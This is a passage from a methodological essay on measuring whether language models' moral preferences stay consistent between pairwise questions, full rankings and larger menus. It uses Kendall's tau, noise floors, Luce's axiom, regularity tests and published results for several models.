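*List length.* Four items have 24 possible orders and six have 720, so exact matches between rankings become rare as the list grows, even if the model is fairly consistent. The tester should also check that each answer contains every item exactly once. Zhao and colleagues saw repeated items in fewer than 1% of rankings, but their lists had only four options. A long list can be split into smaller groups for the model to rank. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) explains why this works under Plackett-Luce, where rankings of any subset follow the same model with the same weights. If there are menu effects, however, the choice of groups will affect the result.

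*Input order.* The order of the options still affects newer models' answers. Wasson and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. Reversing the order within the pairs changed the resulting ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results stayed the same in only three of six comparisons. These were two-option questions answered without reasoning, and a full list has more positions that can affect the answer. The tester should shuffle the list for every repeat, or use a set of orders in which each option appears once in each position. The labels need the same care, since a model could return A, B, C, D regardless of the content. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) shuffled seven statements, labeled them with neutral letters, and asked for a ranking from least to most preferable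 without revealing the intended order.

A model that answers immediately chooses its first place before it has written anything about the other options. If it reasons first, it may settle the whole order while reasoning, perhaps by comparing the options in pairs, and then copy that order into the list. This may make the pairwise and full-ranking formats more alike. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which models reached different conclusions when they could elaborate before answering. The tester should therefore allow reasoning in both formats or in neither, since otherwise a reversal between them could come from the reasoning rather than from the set of options shown.

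*Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) points out that rankings produced in a single step usually don't allow ties. The tester can let the model mark a tie by putting two options on the same line, as long as the two-option questions also allow ties.

Asking a model to rank six actions twenty times gives twenty observations of every pair, which would take 300 two-option questions. The rankings provide less information than 300 separate answers, because one unusual first place affects five pairs at once. Calculations of the margin of error should therefore treat each ranking as one observation, not fifteen. The tester can count how often each option ranks above each of the others, which produces the same kind of table as the pairwise choices, and then apply the same aggregation rule to both. Sorting the options by average place is equivalent to using the Borda score, so a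 tester who does this should use Borda for the pairs too.

A tester can also fit one model to the answers from both formats. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes a package that fits the Plackett-Luce model to complete rankings, rankings of subsets and rankings with ties. A two-option choice is a ranking of a two-item subset, so the tester can fit one set of weights to all the answers and then a separate set to each format. If the separate sets predict the answers much better than the shared set, the two formats give different preferences.

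To find out whether the model's earlier picks affect its later ones, the tester can remove the first-placed action and ask a new question about the other five. If the model often chooses the public report from those five, but rarely puts it second after writing that the users should be warned, then having the warning in its context has changed its answer.

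## Measuring how far the two orderings disagree

Two orderings of the same six actions can differ slightly or almost completely, so a tester needs to measure the difference before looking for its cause. The simplest measure is the number of reversals, which are pairs of actions that the two orderings rank in opposite order. If the only difference is that one ordering puts warning the users just above the public report and the other puts it just below, then one of the fifteen possible pairs is reversed.

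*Kendall's tau* puts the count on the same scale for lists of any length:

tau = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for exactly opposite ones, and it averages 0 for unrelated orderings. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that tau is twice the share of pairs in agreement, minus one, so a score of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs agree. Six items form fifteen pairs, and reversing one of them gives a tau of 0.87. Two random orderings of six items would score that high less than 1% of the time. Some studies instead report Spearman's correlation, which squares the number of places each item moves and so penalises long moves more heavily. The two scores aren't interchangeable, since the same single reversal gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94.

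### Which reversals matter

Tau gives a reversal at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top. Someone who will act only on the model's first recommendation can instead check whether both orderings start with the same action. A more graded approach is to give reversals less weight the further down the list they occur. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, devised by Kumar and Vassilvitskii. With one of its sets of weights for four items, swapping the top two counts for 1/4 and swapping the bottom two counts for 1/64.

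The weights are a matter of judgement, and *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) objects that there is no obvious way to set them. It instead counts the menus on which the two orderings lead to different choices. Six actions make 57 menus of two or more, and someone following an ordering picks the highest-ranked action on each. Swapping the top two actions changes the pick on 16 of the 57 menus, while swapping the bottom two changes it on one. The count is easy to interpret, but it assumes that the chooser follows the same ordering on every menu, which would be false if there were a menu effect.

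Strength of preference also matters, because a reversal between two actions that the model barely separates is less serious than one between actions it separates clearly. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes a weighted accuracy score in which each pair counts in proportion to the gap between the two items' true scores. Moral options have no true scores, but a tester can instead use the distance of each win rate from an even split, so that a 60% preference has a weight of 10 and a 51% preference has a weight of 1. The measure of disagreement is the total weight of the reversed pairs divided by the total weight of all pairs. An exact tie has a weight of zero. *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance* (2024) notes that zero weights allow two different orderings to have a distance of zero, which seems reasonable if they differ only in how they break a tie.

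Another measure weights each disagreement by confidence. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) does this for machine translation scores. For two question formats, the method would calculate a p-value for every pair under each format, which is near 0 if the data strongly favour the first option, near 1 if they strongly favour the second, and 0.5 if they favour neither. The disagreement on a pair is the difference between its two p-values. P-values of 0.05 and 0.95 give a disagreement of 0.9, where 1 is a full reversal, while 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.1.

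### The noise floor

If a model's answers vary, its pairwise choices and full rankings can disagree even when the format has no effect. Suppose a model chooses X over Y 60% of the time and a tester asks twice. The chance of X and then Y is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, and the chance of Y and then X is also 24%, so two independent answers differ 48% of the time. The rate is the same when one answer comes from a two-option question and the other from a full ranking, as long as the model favors X 60% of the time in both.

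The *noise floor* is how often a model's answers disagree when the tester repeats the same format. If the model chooses one of two options with probability p, the noise floor is 2p(1 − p), or 18% for a 90% preference and 50% for an even split. Disagreement between formats suggests a real difference between them only if it exceeds the disagreement within each format.

The disagreement above the noise floor can be small. If the model puts X above Y with probability p in one format and q in the other, the rate at which single answers from the two formats differ exceeds the average of the two noise floors by exactly (p − q)². If p is 60% and q is 47%, answers from different formats differ 50.6% of the time, and the average noise floor is 48.9%. The 13-point change in preference adds less than two points of disagreement. Comparing the shares, 60% and 47%, is a much more sensitive test than comparing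 answers one by one.

Taking a majority over repeated answers lowers the noise floor, but slowly when the preference is weak. With a 60% preference, two majorities of 11 answers each still differ about 37% of the time, and reducing this to 4% takes about 100 answers each. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that 11 answers were enough, on average, to recover the majority of 50 with 95% probability. In that study, two older OpenAI models chose the better of two responses on 29 mostly non-moral tasks. Many of the questions were lopsided. On average, about 14% of answers fell outside the majority, but on the typical question only 4% to 6% did. The 11-answer average is therefore a poor guide to how many answers are needed for close pairs, which are the most likely to reverse.

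Noise floors also vary a good deal between models, so a tester can't rely on one measured in a study of another model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) asked three models the same moral questions again days or weeks later. A Claude Haiku model gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8%, but a model listed as Luna only 85.6%.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compared the effect of format changes with a measured noise floor. Four models, now superseded, judged who was at fault in personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. When the models had to explain their verdict before giving it instead of afterwards, DeepSeek V3 changed 27% of its verdicts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 13%. Each rate was about twice the model's noise floor, which was 13.4% for DeepSeek and 6.2% for Claude, so DeepSeek's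 higher rate doesn't by itself show that it is more sensitive to format.

Even this comparison is not quite like for like. The noise floors came from nearly 3,000 conflicts, and the format test from 100 that the researchers chose to balance the types of verdict. That gave extra weight to cases where blame is shared or absent, on which the models' answers vary most. The counting rules also differed, since a conflict counted towards the noise floor if any of three repeated answers differed, whereas the tests of small edits to the story compared one new answer with the majority of three. If there are only two possible verdicts, a new answer differs from that majority between a third and two thirds as often as the three answers fail to agree, so the average noise floor of 8.3% would correspond to roughly 3% to 6%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after trivial edits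 as mostly noise, but that figure may include a real effect. The safest noise floor comes from the same questions as the format comparison and uses the same rule for counting a change.

The way questions are presented can produce large disagreements within a single format, even without sampling noise. Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling noise by reading Grok's answer probabilities. In one set of seven moral violations, swapping which violation came first in each question moved physical harm from worst to second least bad. The two orderings disagree on 18 of 21 pairs, a tau of −0.71. A tester who had used only one presentation order and then found a very different full ranking might easily have blamed the ranking format for the difference.

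To compare whole orderings, the tester can build two from pairwise choices and two from full rankings, each from a separate set of answers, and calculate tau within and between the formats. Each ordering should use the same number of answers, because orderings built from fewer answers are noisier. Pokharel and colleagues use tau to compare separate runs of the same pairwise procedure. If tau between two pairwise orderings from the same model were only 0.88, a tau of 0.87 between formats would be unremarkable.

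### Pairs against six-way choices in 1,079 dilemmas

The study by Jotautaitė and colleagues that supplied the software dilemma can be used to compare pairwise choices directly with choices from longer lists. For each of the 1,079 dilemmas, the researchers asked models about the six actions singly, in pairs, in threes and all together, leaving the models' ordinary randomness on. They published six-way results for nine models and pairwise results for four of these: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. All are now old, so the figures are more useful as a worked example than as a guide to current models.

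In the six-way question, the model picks only its first choice. Sorting the foundations by how often the model chose them gives an ordering, but not the one it would give if asked to rank all six. A foundation that always came second in the model's rankings would never be chosen, so it would finish last.

GPT-4o chose the care action over the fairness action in 60% of dilemmas when it saw only those two. When it saw all six actions, it chose fairness in 33% of dilemmas and care in 29%. The other four foundations were in the same order both times, with liberty third, then authority, sanctity and loyalty. The two orderings therefore disagree on one of the fifteen pairs, which gives a tau of 0.87.

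A noise floor, the rate at which a model's answers change when the same question is repeated, would help show whether the reversal is more than noise. The study reports no repeats of the pairwise or six-way questions, and the noise floor can't be calculated from the pooled shares. A 60% share for care could come from a model that always chooses care in 60% of the dilemmas and never in the rest, which gives a noise floor of zero, or from one that chooses care with 60% probability in every dilemma, which gives a noise floor of 48%. The tables do allow an estimate of the sampling error in each share, if the dilemmas are treated as independent.

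In the pairs, the 60% for care has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Among the six, GPT-4o chose either care or fairness in about 670 dilemmas, and care accounts for 47% of those, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The drop of 13 points is more than five times its own standard error of 2.4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. (It need not be a menu effect, though, because both shares pool many different dilemmas.)

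GPT-4o clearly favoured care less in the six-way question than in pairs, but the evidence that fairness leads care among the six is weaker. The lead is 4 points with a standard error of 2.4, or about 1.7 standard errors. Because the published shares are rounded to whole percentages, the true lead could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1 standard errors. Tau reflects only the reversal, which is the less certain part of the finding.

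Tau also doesn't reflect larger changes elsewhere in the table. GPT-4o chose fairness over authority in 58% of dilemmas when it saw only those two. When it chose among all six, it picked fairness 33% of the time and authority 9%, so fairness has 79% of their combined share. Fairness's share against sanctity rises from 62% to just over 80%. Both changes are bigger than the one between care and fairness, but neither counts as a reversal because fairness was already ahead.

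The table compares the four models. Its last two columns give the weighted share of disagreement. The first of these columns uses weights from the pairs (the distance from an even split), and the second uses weights from the six-way question (the gap between the two foundations' shares).

| Model | Care and fairness in pairs | Care and fairness among six | Reversals | Tau | Weighted by pairs | Weighted by six-way choices |
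|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% and 40% | 29% and 33% | 1 | 0.87 | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3 | 53% and 47% | 26% and 36% | 1 | 0.87 | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 51% and 49% | 28% and 37% | 2 | 0.73 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% and 44% | 33% and 27% | 0 | 0.93 | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3 has the same tau as GPT-4o, but its less certain preference is the one in pairs. Its preference for care in pairs is only about two standard errors from an even split, while its preference for fairness among the six is clear, at more than four standard errors. Claude 3.5 has a second reversal, between authority and liberty, but in pairs it was almost evenly divided on both. GPT-3.5 barely changed, with care at 56% in pairs and 55% of the combined share among the six. Its tau is below 1 only because authority and liberty tie in the six-way question.

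The choice of weights inverts the comparison among the three models with reversals. Claude 3.5's two orderings disagree the least of the three when the weights come from the pairs, and the most when they come from the six-way choices. A tester who reports a weighted measure should therefore say which format supplied the weights, or report the results for both.

The ordering from the single-action questions differs from the six-way ordering much more than the pairwise ordering does. GPT-4o agreed to the sanctity action in 83% of dilemmas, second to care, and to the fairness action in 68%, which puts fairness fifth. This ordering has six reversals relative to the six-way ordering, and a tau of 0.20. However, yes-or-no questions measure whether a model finds an action acceptable, and a model can accept several actions without preferring any of them. Claude 3 is more consistent than GPT-4o on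 this comparison, with two reversals and a tie, although Jotautaitė and colleagues call GPT-4o the most consistent model across the formats.

Sanctity and loyalty may rank low partly because the researchers found it hard to write equally convincing actions for every foundation. They judged care well represented in 1,068 of the dilemmas but sanctity in only 803. This matters less for comparing the formats, which use the same actions, than for claims about what the models value. I have found no repeat of the six-foundation comparison on current models. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but its four-option menus add compromises and new ways of framing the conflict.

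### Persistent differences with few reversals

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) uses shopping decisions to show how to separate a lasting difference between formats from noise. Six models were given short descriptions of what a customer wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. Some questions asked for the most the customer would pay for a single item. Others showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

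The two kinds of answer should be consistent. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $220, and up to $400 for one that costs $360. The first flight is then worth $80 more than its price and the second $40 more, so the model's answer about the pair should be that the second flight needs to be $40 cheaper to match the first.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages for 48 pairs of offers. They counted a difference if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, which should happen by chance in only two or three of the 48 pairs. They counted a reversal only if the two kinds of question favoured different offers and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

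| Model | Pairs with a clear difference | Pairs with a clear reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

GPT-5.5 gave clearly different valuations for 40 pairs but clearly changed its preferred offer in just one. Counting only reversals would make it look almost perfectly consistent. More repetition would shrink the random error around each average but leave the gap between the averages.

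The researchers also checked consistency within the two-offer format by comparing a direct answer about two offers with the sum of two answers that linked them through a third offer. For every model, these disagreed less often than the two formats did. For GPT-5.5, 39% of these comparisons showed a clear difference, against 83% of those between formats. Part of that gap may be statistical, because adding two answers widens the confidence interval and makes a difference harder to detect.

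Ford and colleagues fitted a single set of valuations as closely as possible to all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, so the larger errors may not be due to hotels themselves.

The study's judgements are about what a described customer would pay, not the model's own moral priorities. No question showed more than two items, so the study provides no evidence about menu effects. Its strict test for a reversal can still be applied to moral orderings. GPT-4o's reversal of care and fairness fails the test because the six-way lead is too small, and both of Claude 3.5's reversals fail because its pairwise choices were nearly even. Claude 3's reversal is so close to the threshold that rounding in the published figures could decide whether it passes.

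## Telling a menu effect from noise and averaging

GPT-4o's preference for care over fairness fell from 60% in pairs to 47% among six actions. The drop is too large to be sampling error, but it may not be a menu effect. It could come from pooling more than a thousand different dilemmas, or from answers being more random in one format than in the other. Three requirements from choice theory help separate these causes.

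### Three requirements and what breaks them

*Contraction consistency*, which the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha, applies to definite choices. It is the same idea as Kalai and colleagues' version of IIA. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C(A) is the set of options that a chooser would accept from a menu A, and the requirement is

if B ⊆ A, then B ∩ C(A) ⊆ C(B).

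An option that is acceptable on a long menu must stay acceptable when other options are removed. A model that always follows one ranking can't break this rule, because the best of six actions is also the best of any pair that includes it. But a model whose answers vary will sometimes break it by chance.

*Luce's constant ratio* applies to shares of repeated choices. Let p(a, A) be the share of answers in which the model chooses option a from menu A. As *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) explains, Luce's choice axiom amounts to

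p(a, {a, b}) / p(b, {a, b}) = p(a, A) / p(b, A)

for every menu A that contains both options. GPT-4o's ratio of care to fairness is 1.5 in pairs (60 to 40) and about 0.9 among six (29 to 33), so its pooled choices break the rule.

Adding a near-duplicate option is the classic way to break Luce's rule. Suppose a model picks the private warning half the time and the public report half the time, and the tester adds a second wording of the report. Under Luce's rule, the warning would fall to a third, although the model has no new action to consider. A more sensible chooser would keep the warning at a half and split the rest between the two wordings, which raises the ratio of the warning to the original report from one to two. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* tested this on a model that sorts texts into categories by adding a paraphrase of the strongest wrong answer.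 The right answer's probability fell from 66% to 64%, while under Luce's rule it would have fallen to about 49%. Its odds against the original wrong answer rose from about 1.9 to 2.7.

Failures of Luce's rule seem to be common in language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested six requirements of economic rationality, and models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

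*Regularity*, under which an added option can't raise another option's share, is weaker than Luce's rule. In the standard definition, which *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) gives,

p(x, S) ≥ p(x, T) whenever x is in S and S ⊆ T.

The survey example in *Measuring the Machine* would break even this rule, since "very important" gains nine points when "not at all important" is added to the list.

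Choosing in two steps can break regularity. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) analyses choosers who first cut the menu to a shortlist and then pick from the shortlist by Luce's rule. The shares are regular for all possible strengths only if the shortlisting satisfies contraction consistency and property beta. Under property beta, a chooser who shortlists two options from a small menu must shortlist both or neither from a larger menu that contains it. For example, adding the public report to the menu might remove the private warning from a model's shortlist, and some of the warning's share could then go to a third action.

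### What a mixture of orderings can and can't do

A model might follow one of two fixed orderings each time it answers. Half the time it ranks the warning first, the public report second and the internal fix third, and half the time it uses the reverse order. Asked to choose between the warning and the report, it splits evenly. When the internal fix is added to the menu, it picks the warning half the time, the internal fix half the time, and the report never. The ratio of warning to report choices goes from one to infinity, which violates Luce's rule. Yet the model compares the warning and the report in the same way on both menus. The report is never chosen from the larger menu because the ordering that ranks it above the warning ranks the internal fix higher still.

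No such mixture of orderings can violate regularity. An ordering that ranks x first in a long menu also ranks x first in any shorter menu drawn from it that includes x, so averaging over orderings can't make x less likely to be chosen from the shorter menu. Economists call these mixtures *random utility models*, and Berbeglia (2018), in *The Generalized Stochastic Preference Choice Model*, points out that they can't reproduce the decoy effect for this reason. A failure of regularity is therefore much stronger evidence of a menu effect than a failure of Luce's rule, which is weak evidence.

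Regularity doesn't catch every pattern that mixtures rule out. Suppose a model picks a over b in 50% of answers. Adding c lowers a's share to 30%, and so does adding d instead. Adding both lowers it to 5%. Each step is a fall, as regularity requires. But if c takes 20 points from a and d takes 20 points, the two together can't take more than 40, and here they take 45. The *Block-Marschak conditions* cover cases like this. The one that fails here is

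p(a, {a, b}) − p(a, {a, b, c}) − p(a, {a, b, d}) + p(a, {a, b, c, d}) ≥ 0.

For a mixture, the left side is the share of orderings that place c and d above a, and a above b. Here it is minus 5%, and a share can't be negative, so no mixture fits these choice shares. Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, credits Falmagne with proving that some mixture of orderings fits a set of choice shares if and only if all conditions of this kind hold.

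The full test needs answers from all 57 menus of two or more actions, but Jotautaitė and colleagues used only 36, leaving out the menus of four and five. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) discusses an alternative test, by McFadden and Richter, that works when menus are missing. In practice, a program can search for a weighting of the 720 possible orderings of six actions that reproduces the observed shares. If no weighting comes close enough, fixed orderings can't explain the data.

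### The care and fairness reversal without a menu effect

A mixture can arise simply because different dilemmas call for different orderings. Suppose GPT-4o has one fixed ranking of the six actions in each dilemma and follows it whichever actions are on the menu. Its top-ranked action is then the one it picks when offered all six, which is fairness in 33% of dilemmas, care in 29%, and one of the other four actions in the remaining 38%.

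If the other four actions are removed, fairness still wins in the 33% of dilemmas where it ranked first, and care in its 29%. In the remaining 38%, the model chooses whichever of the two it ranks higher. If it ranks care higher in about four fifths of those, care gains 31 points and fairness gains 7. The totals are then 60% for care and 40% for fairness, exactly the published result for pairs. In this account, care often loses first place to liberty or authority but still ranks above fairness.

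If a model's rankings are fixed, care's share in pairs can't be lower than its six-way share, or higher than 100% minus fairness's six-way share. For GPT-4o, that allows anything from 29% to 67%. Fixed rankings could also account for the other two models whose orderings reversed, but care would have to beat fairness in about 71% of the dilemmas where neither is the six-way choice for Claude 3, and in about 66% for Claude 3.5. These calculations don't prove that the models have fixed rankings, and they cover only one pair of foundations.

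Pooled shares can't show whether the choice between two actions reverses within a dilemma, so the formats need to be compared dilemma by dilemma. In the 33% of dilemmas where GPT-4o picked fairness from all six actions, a fixed ranking implies that it should also pick fairness over care. Where it picked care from six, it should pick care from the pair. In the other 38%, a fixed ranking allows either choice. If care wins the pair in dilemmas where fairness won among six, and does so more often than repeats of the same question would produce, then the assumption of a fixed ranking is wrong.

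Full rankings would provide another check. If GPT-4o wrote out its fixed ranking in each dilemma, care would rank above fairness in 60% of the rankings, the same share as in its pairwise choices, even though fairness came first more often. Fixed rankings can therefore explain why pairwise choices conflict with first choices from a menu, but not why they would conflict with the order of the same two options in full rankings.

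### When one format is noisier than the other

Different amounts of noise can cause a conflict of that second kind. Suppose a model slightly prefers care in 60 dilemmas and strongly prefers fairness in 40. In a format with no noise, it chooses care 60% of the time. Noise can bring the slight preferences close to 50% while barely changing the strong ones. If the model chooses care in 52% of its answers to the first group and 2% of its answers to the second, care's overall share is 32%. The pooled preference has reversed, although the model favours the same action in each dilemma in both formats.

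Economists have the same difficulty in comparing choices with valuations. A person either chooses between a gamble and a sum of money or names the sum worth as much to them as the gamble. In many experiments, people look more cautious when they choose than when they name a sum. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out how much the two results can differ if each person has one stable preference and the two formats have different amounts of noise. If the noise is symmetric, each person's chance of favouring the safe option must be on the same side of 50% in both formats. But the share of the whole group that favours it can differ by up to 50 percentage points between formats if noise levels vary between people.

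The researchers then reanalyzed 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% gave results clearly incompatible with stable preferences. A second collection of data had choices and valuations from the same people. Using these data and also assuming that preferences and noise follow bell curves, the researchers rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, although the deviations had no consistent direction. So pooled data can hide real differences between formats as well as suggest false ones. In tests of language models, each dilemma corresponds to a person in these experiments, and a tester can ask about the same dilemma a hundred times.

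*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* has a useful way to subtract noise when the amount differs between menus. The tester measures the log of the odds between two options on a short menu and a long one, and runs each menu twice. The *squared excess* is

(difference between menus)² − ½ × [(difference between the two short-menu runs)² + (difference between the two long-menu runs)²].

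This excess averages zero if there is only noise. Otherwise it averages the square of the real shift, however noisy each menu is. In the study's two main datasets, adding one option typically changed the odds by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.7, which was 1.2 to 3 times the noise. A positive excess shows that Luce's ratio has changed. A mixture of orderings can also change it, so the tester still has to check regularity before concluding there is a menu effect.

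### Loyalty in the three-way questions

Jotautaitė and colleagues' questions with three actions can be used to test regularity. GPT-4o chose the loyalty action over the care action in 13% of dilemmas, but it chose loyalty in 23% when the fairness action was also on the menu. The rise of ten points is about six times its standard error. Pooling different dilemmas can't explain it, because averaging fixed orderings never raises an option's share when another option is added.

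The same thing happened with every third action and in all four models. The table shows how often each model chose loyalty.

| Model | Care and loyalty only | Fairness added | Authority added | Liberty added | Sanctity added | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 27% | 27% | 30% | 26% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 23% | 24% | 27% | 25% | 4% |
| Claude 3 | 17% | 21% | 22% | 23% | 26% | 3% |
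| Claude 3.5 | 15% | 20% | 21% | 24% | 24% | 3% |

This would be a strange menu effect, because adding any third action would make loyalty more attractive, but offering the full menu would make loyalty almost vanish.

Random answering is a simpler explanation. Suppose that in some fraction r of the three-way questions GPT-4o picks an action at random, giving each a one-third chance, and that otherwise loyalty keeps its 13%. To reach 23%, r has to satisfy

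(1 − r) × 0.13 + r/3 = 0.23,

which makes r about 49%. The non-random answers would then be 50% care, 37% fairness and 13% loyalty, and those shares are compatible with the pairs. The question with liberty would need more, about two thirds, and even that fits only if rounding or sampling error helps a little.

Noise could explain the result only if the three-way questions were much noisier than the others. A constant rate of random answering can't break regularity, because a random answer is less likely to land on loyalty as the menu grows. If the model answers at random at a rate r, those answers alone give loyalty a share of r/2 in pairs and r/6 among six options. Loyalty's actual shares were 13% and 4%, so r is at most 26% in pairs and 24% among six. It is hard to see why a model would answer at random half the time with three options but much less often with two or six. An error in the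 procedure, such as matching the shuffled options to the wrong foundations, would produce the same pattern. This is a guess, but the rest of GPT-4o's results fit it. All 60 of its shares in the three-way questions are between 23% and 48%, as if something had pulled them towards a third. The three-way share is higher than the matching share in a pair in 15 of the 120 possible comparisons, and all 15 are for loyalty or sanctity, the two foundations GPT-4o chose least.

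Uneven data could also matter, since the researchers judged loyalty well represented in only 821 of the 1,079 dilemmas. If the three-way shares came from fewer dilemmas than the pairs, the table might show a violation of regularity that isn't present in the model's choices. But the selection would have to be extreme. Loyalty beat care in about 140 dilemmas, which is 23% of about 610, so the three-way question would have had to drop more than 450 dilemmas and keep every one in which loyalty had won.

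Repeating a single dilemma could distinguish a menu effect from noise and averaging. The tester would pick a dilemma in which the model chooses care over loyalty in all of 100 answers, then ask it another 100 times with a third action, fairness, added. If half the answers are random, loyalty should get about a sixth of them, and roughly the same share in every such dilemma. If loyalty got 50% in one dilemma, random answering would not be enough to explain it, since even purely random answers would give loyalty only a third. The added action would be the likely cause.

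The tester can also measure random answering directly by offering one reasonable action and two absurd ones, such as selling the users' data or publishing their passwords. If the model picks an absurd action in 20% of answers, it is answering at random about 30% of the time.

### Evidence for several orderings in one model

The averaging argument assumed one ranking per dilemma. Chawla and colleagues checked whether a model's answers to the same questions reflected several rankings. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, including the Moral Machine dilemmas. The dilemmas used 50 characters, each defined by a type of person and, in some cases, a crossing signal.

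The researchers first tested whether a single noisy ordering could have produced the answers. If a model adds the same kind of random noise to every option's score, its choices satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time, then i beats k at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of this on average. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from a noisy single ordering fitted to the same answers, to see how large a shortfall chance would produce.

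The real shortfalls were larger in nearly every case. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and option order separately, so mixing prompts or option orders did not cause it.

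The conclusion that no single noisy ordering fits is slightly too strong, because the test assumes equal noise for every option. Thurstone's model allows unequal noise, so it can fail the test even with only one ordering. Suppose j always has a score of 0.9, k always has 0, and i averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Then i beats j 54% of the time and j beats k every time, but i beats k only 84% of the time. The term "random utility" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. Chawla and colleagues use it for models with independent, identical noise. The broader meaning includes mixtures of orderings, and *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that such mixtures can fail even the weakest form of stochastic transitivity.

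The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. For each answer, the mixture selects one component with some probability. The answer is then either a coin toss or a choice based on that component's strengths. To summarise the result, they calculated an effective number of components,

exp(−Σ π(k) log π(k)),

where π(k) is the weight of component k. This is 1 if one component has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

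| Model | Effective components in the Moral Machine task |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |

Human answers gave 2.57. Their largest component, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ordering resembled the largest component.

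DeepSeek's 4.89 may be inaccurate because it is almost the maximum the program allowed, and in tests on artificial data the program was less accurate with five components than with fewer. The fit for Qwen 2.5 was also unreliable by the researchers' checks. Gemma 4 has one component but still failed the test for a single noisy ordering under every wording and order, so something other than several orderings must be involved, perhaps unequal noise.

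To check that the mixture wasn't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the model's choices on them. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and on a factual task about the half-lives of isotopes. Since it helped on a factual task, several components need not mean several sets of values. When comparing city populations, DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third in two components and forty-first in the largest one, a pattern the researchers call structured confusion. They acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like extra components, and that they have no independent evidence that the components exist inside the model.

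All of these questions had two options, so the study did not test for menu effects. Pairs alone also may not be enough to tell which orderings a model mixes. The model that alternates between "warning, report, internal fix" and its reverse splits evenly on all three pairs, and so does one that alternates between "report, warning, internal fix" and its reverse. When all three options are offered together, the first model never chooses the report and the second never chooses the warning. A tester who wants to identify the orderings therefore needs some longer menus as well.

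### Modelling preferences and lapses together

A *lapse* is an answer that ignores the options' merits. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate a model's preferences and its errors at the same time. For a single decision with n options, their formula reduces to

P(a) = (1 − ε) × exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)) + ε/n,

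where u is the value of an option, β is the precision of the choice, ε is the lapse rate, and the sum runs over every option b on the menu. Low precision mostly causes mistakes between options of similar value. Lapses are as likely to land on a terrible option as on a good one, which helps to tell the two apart.

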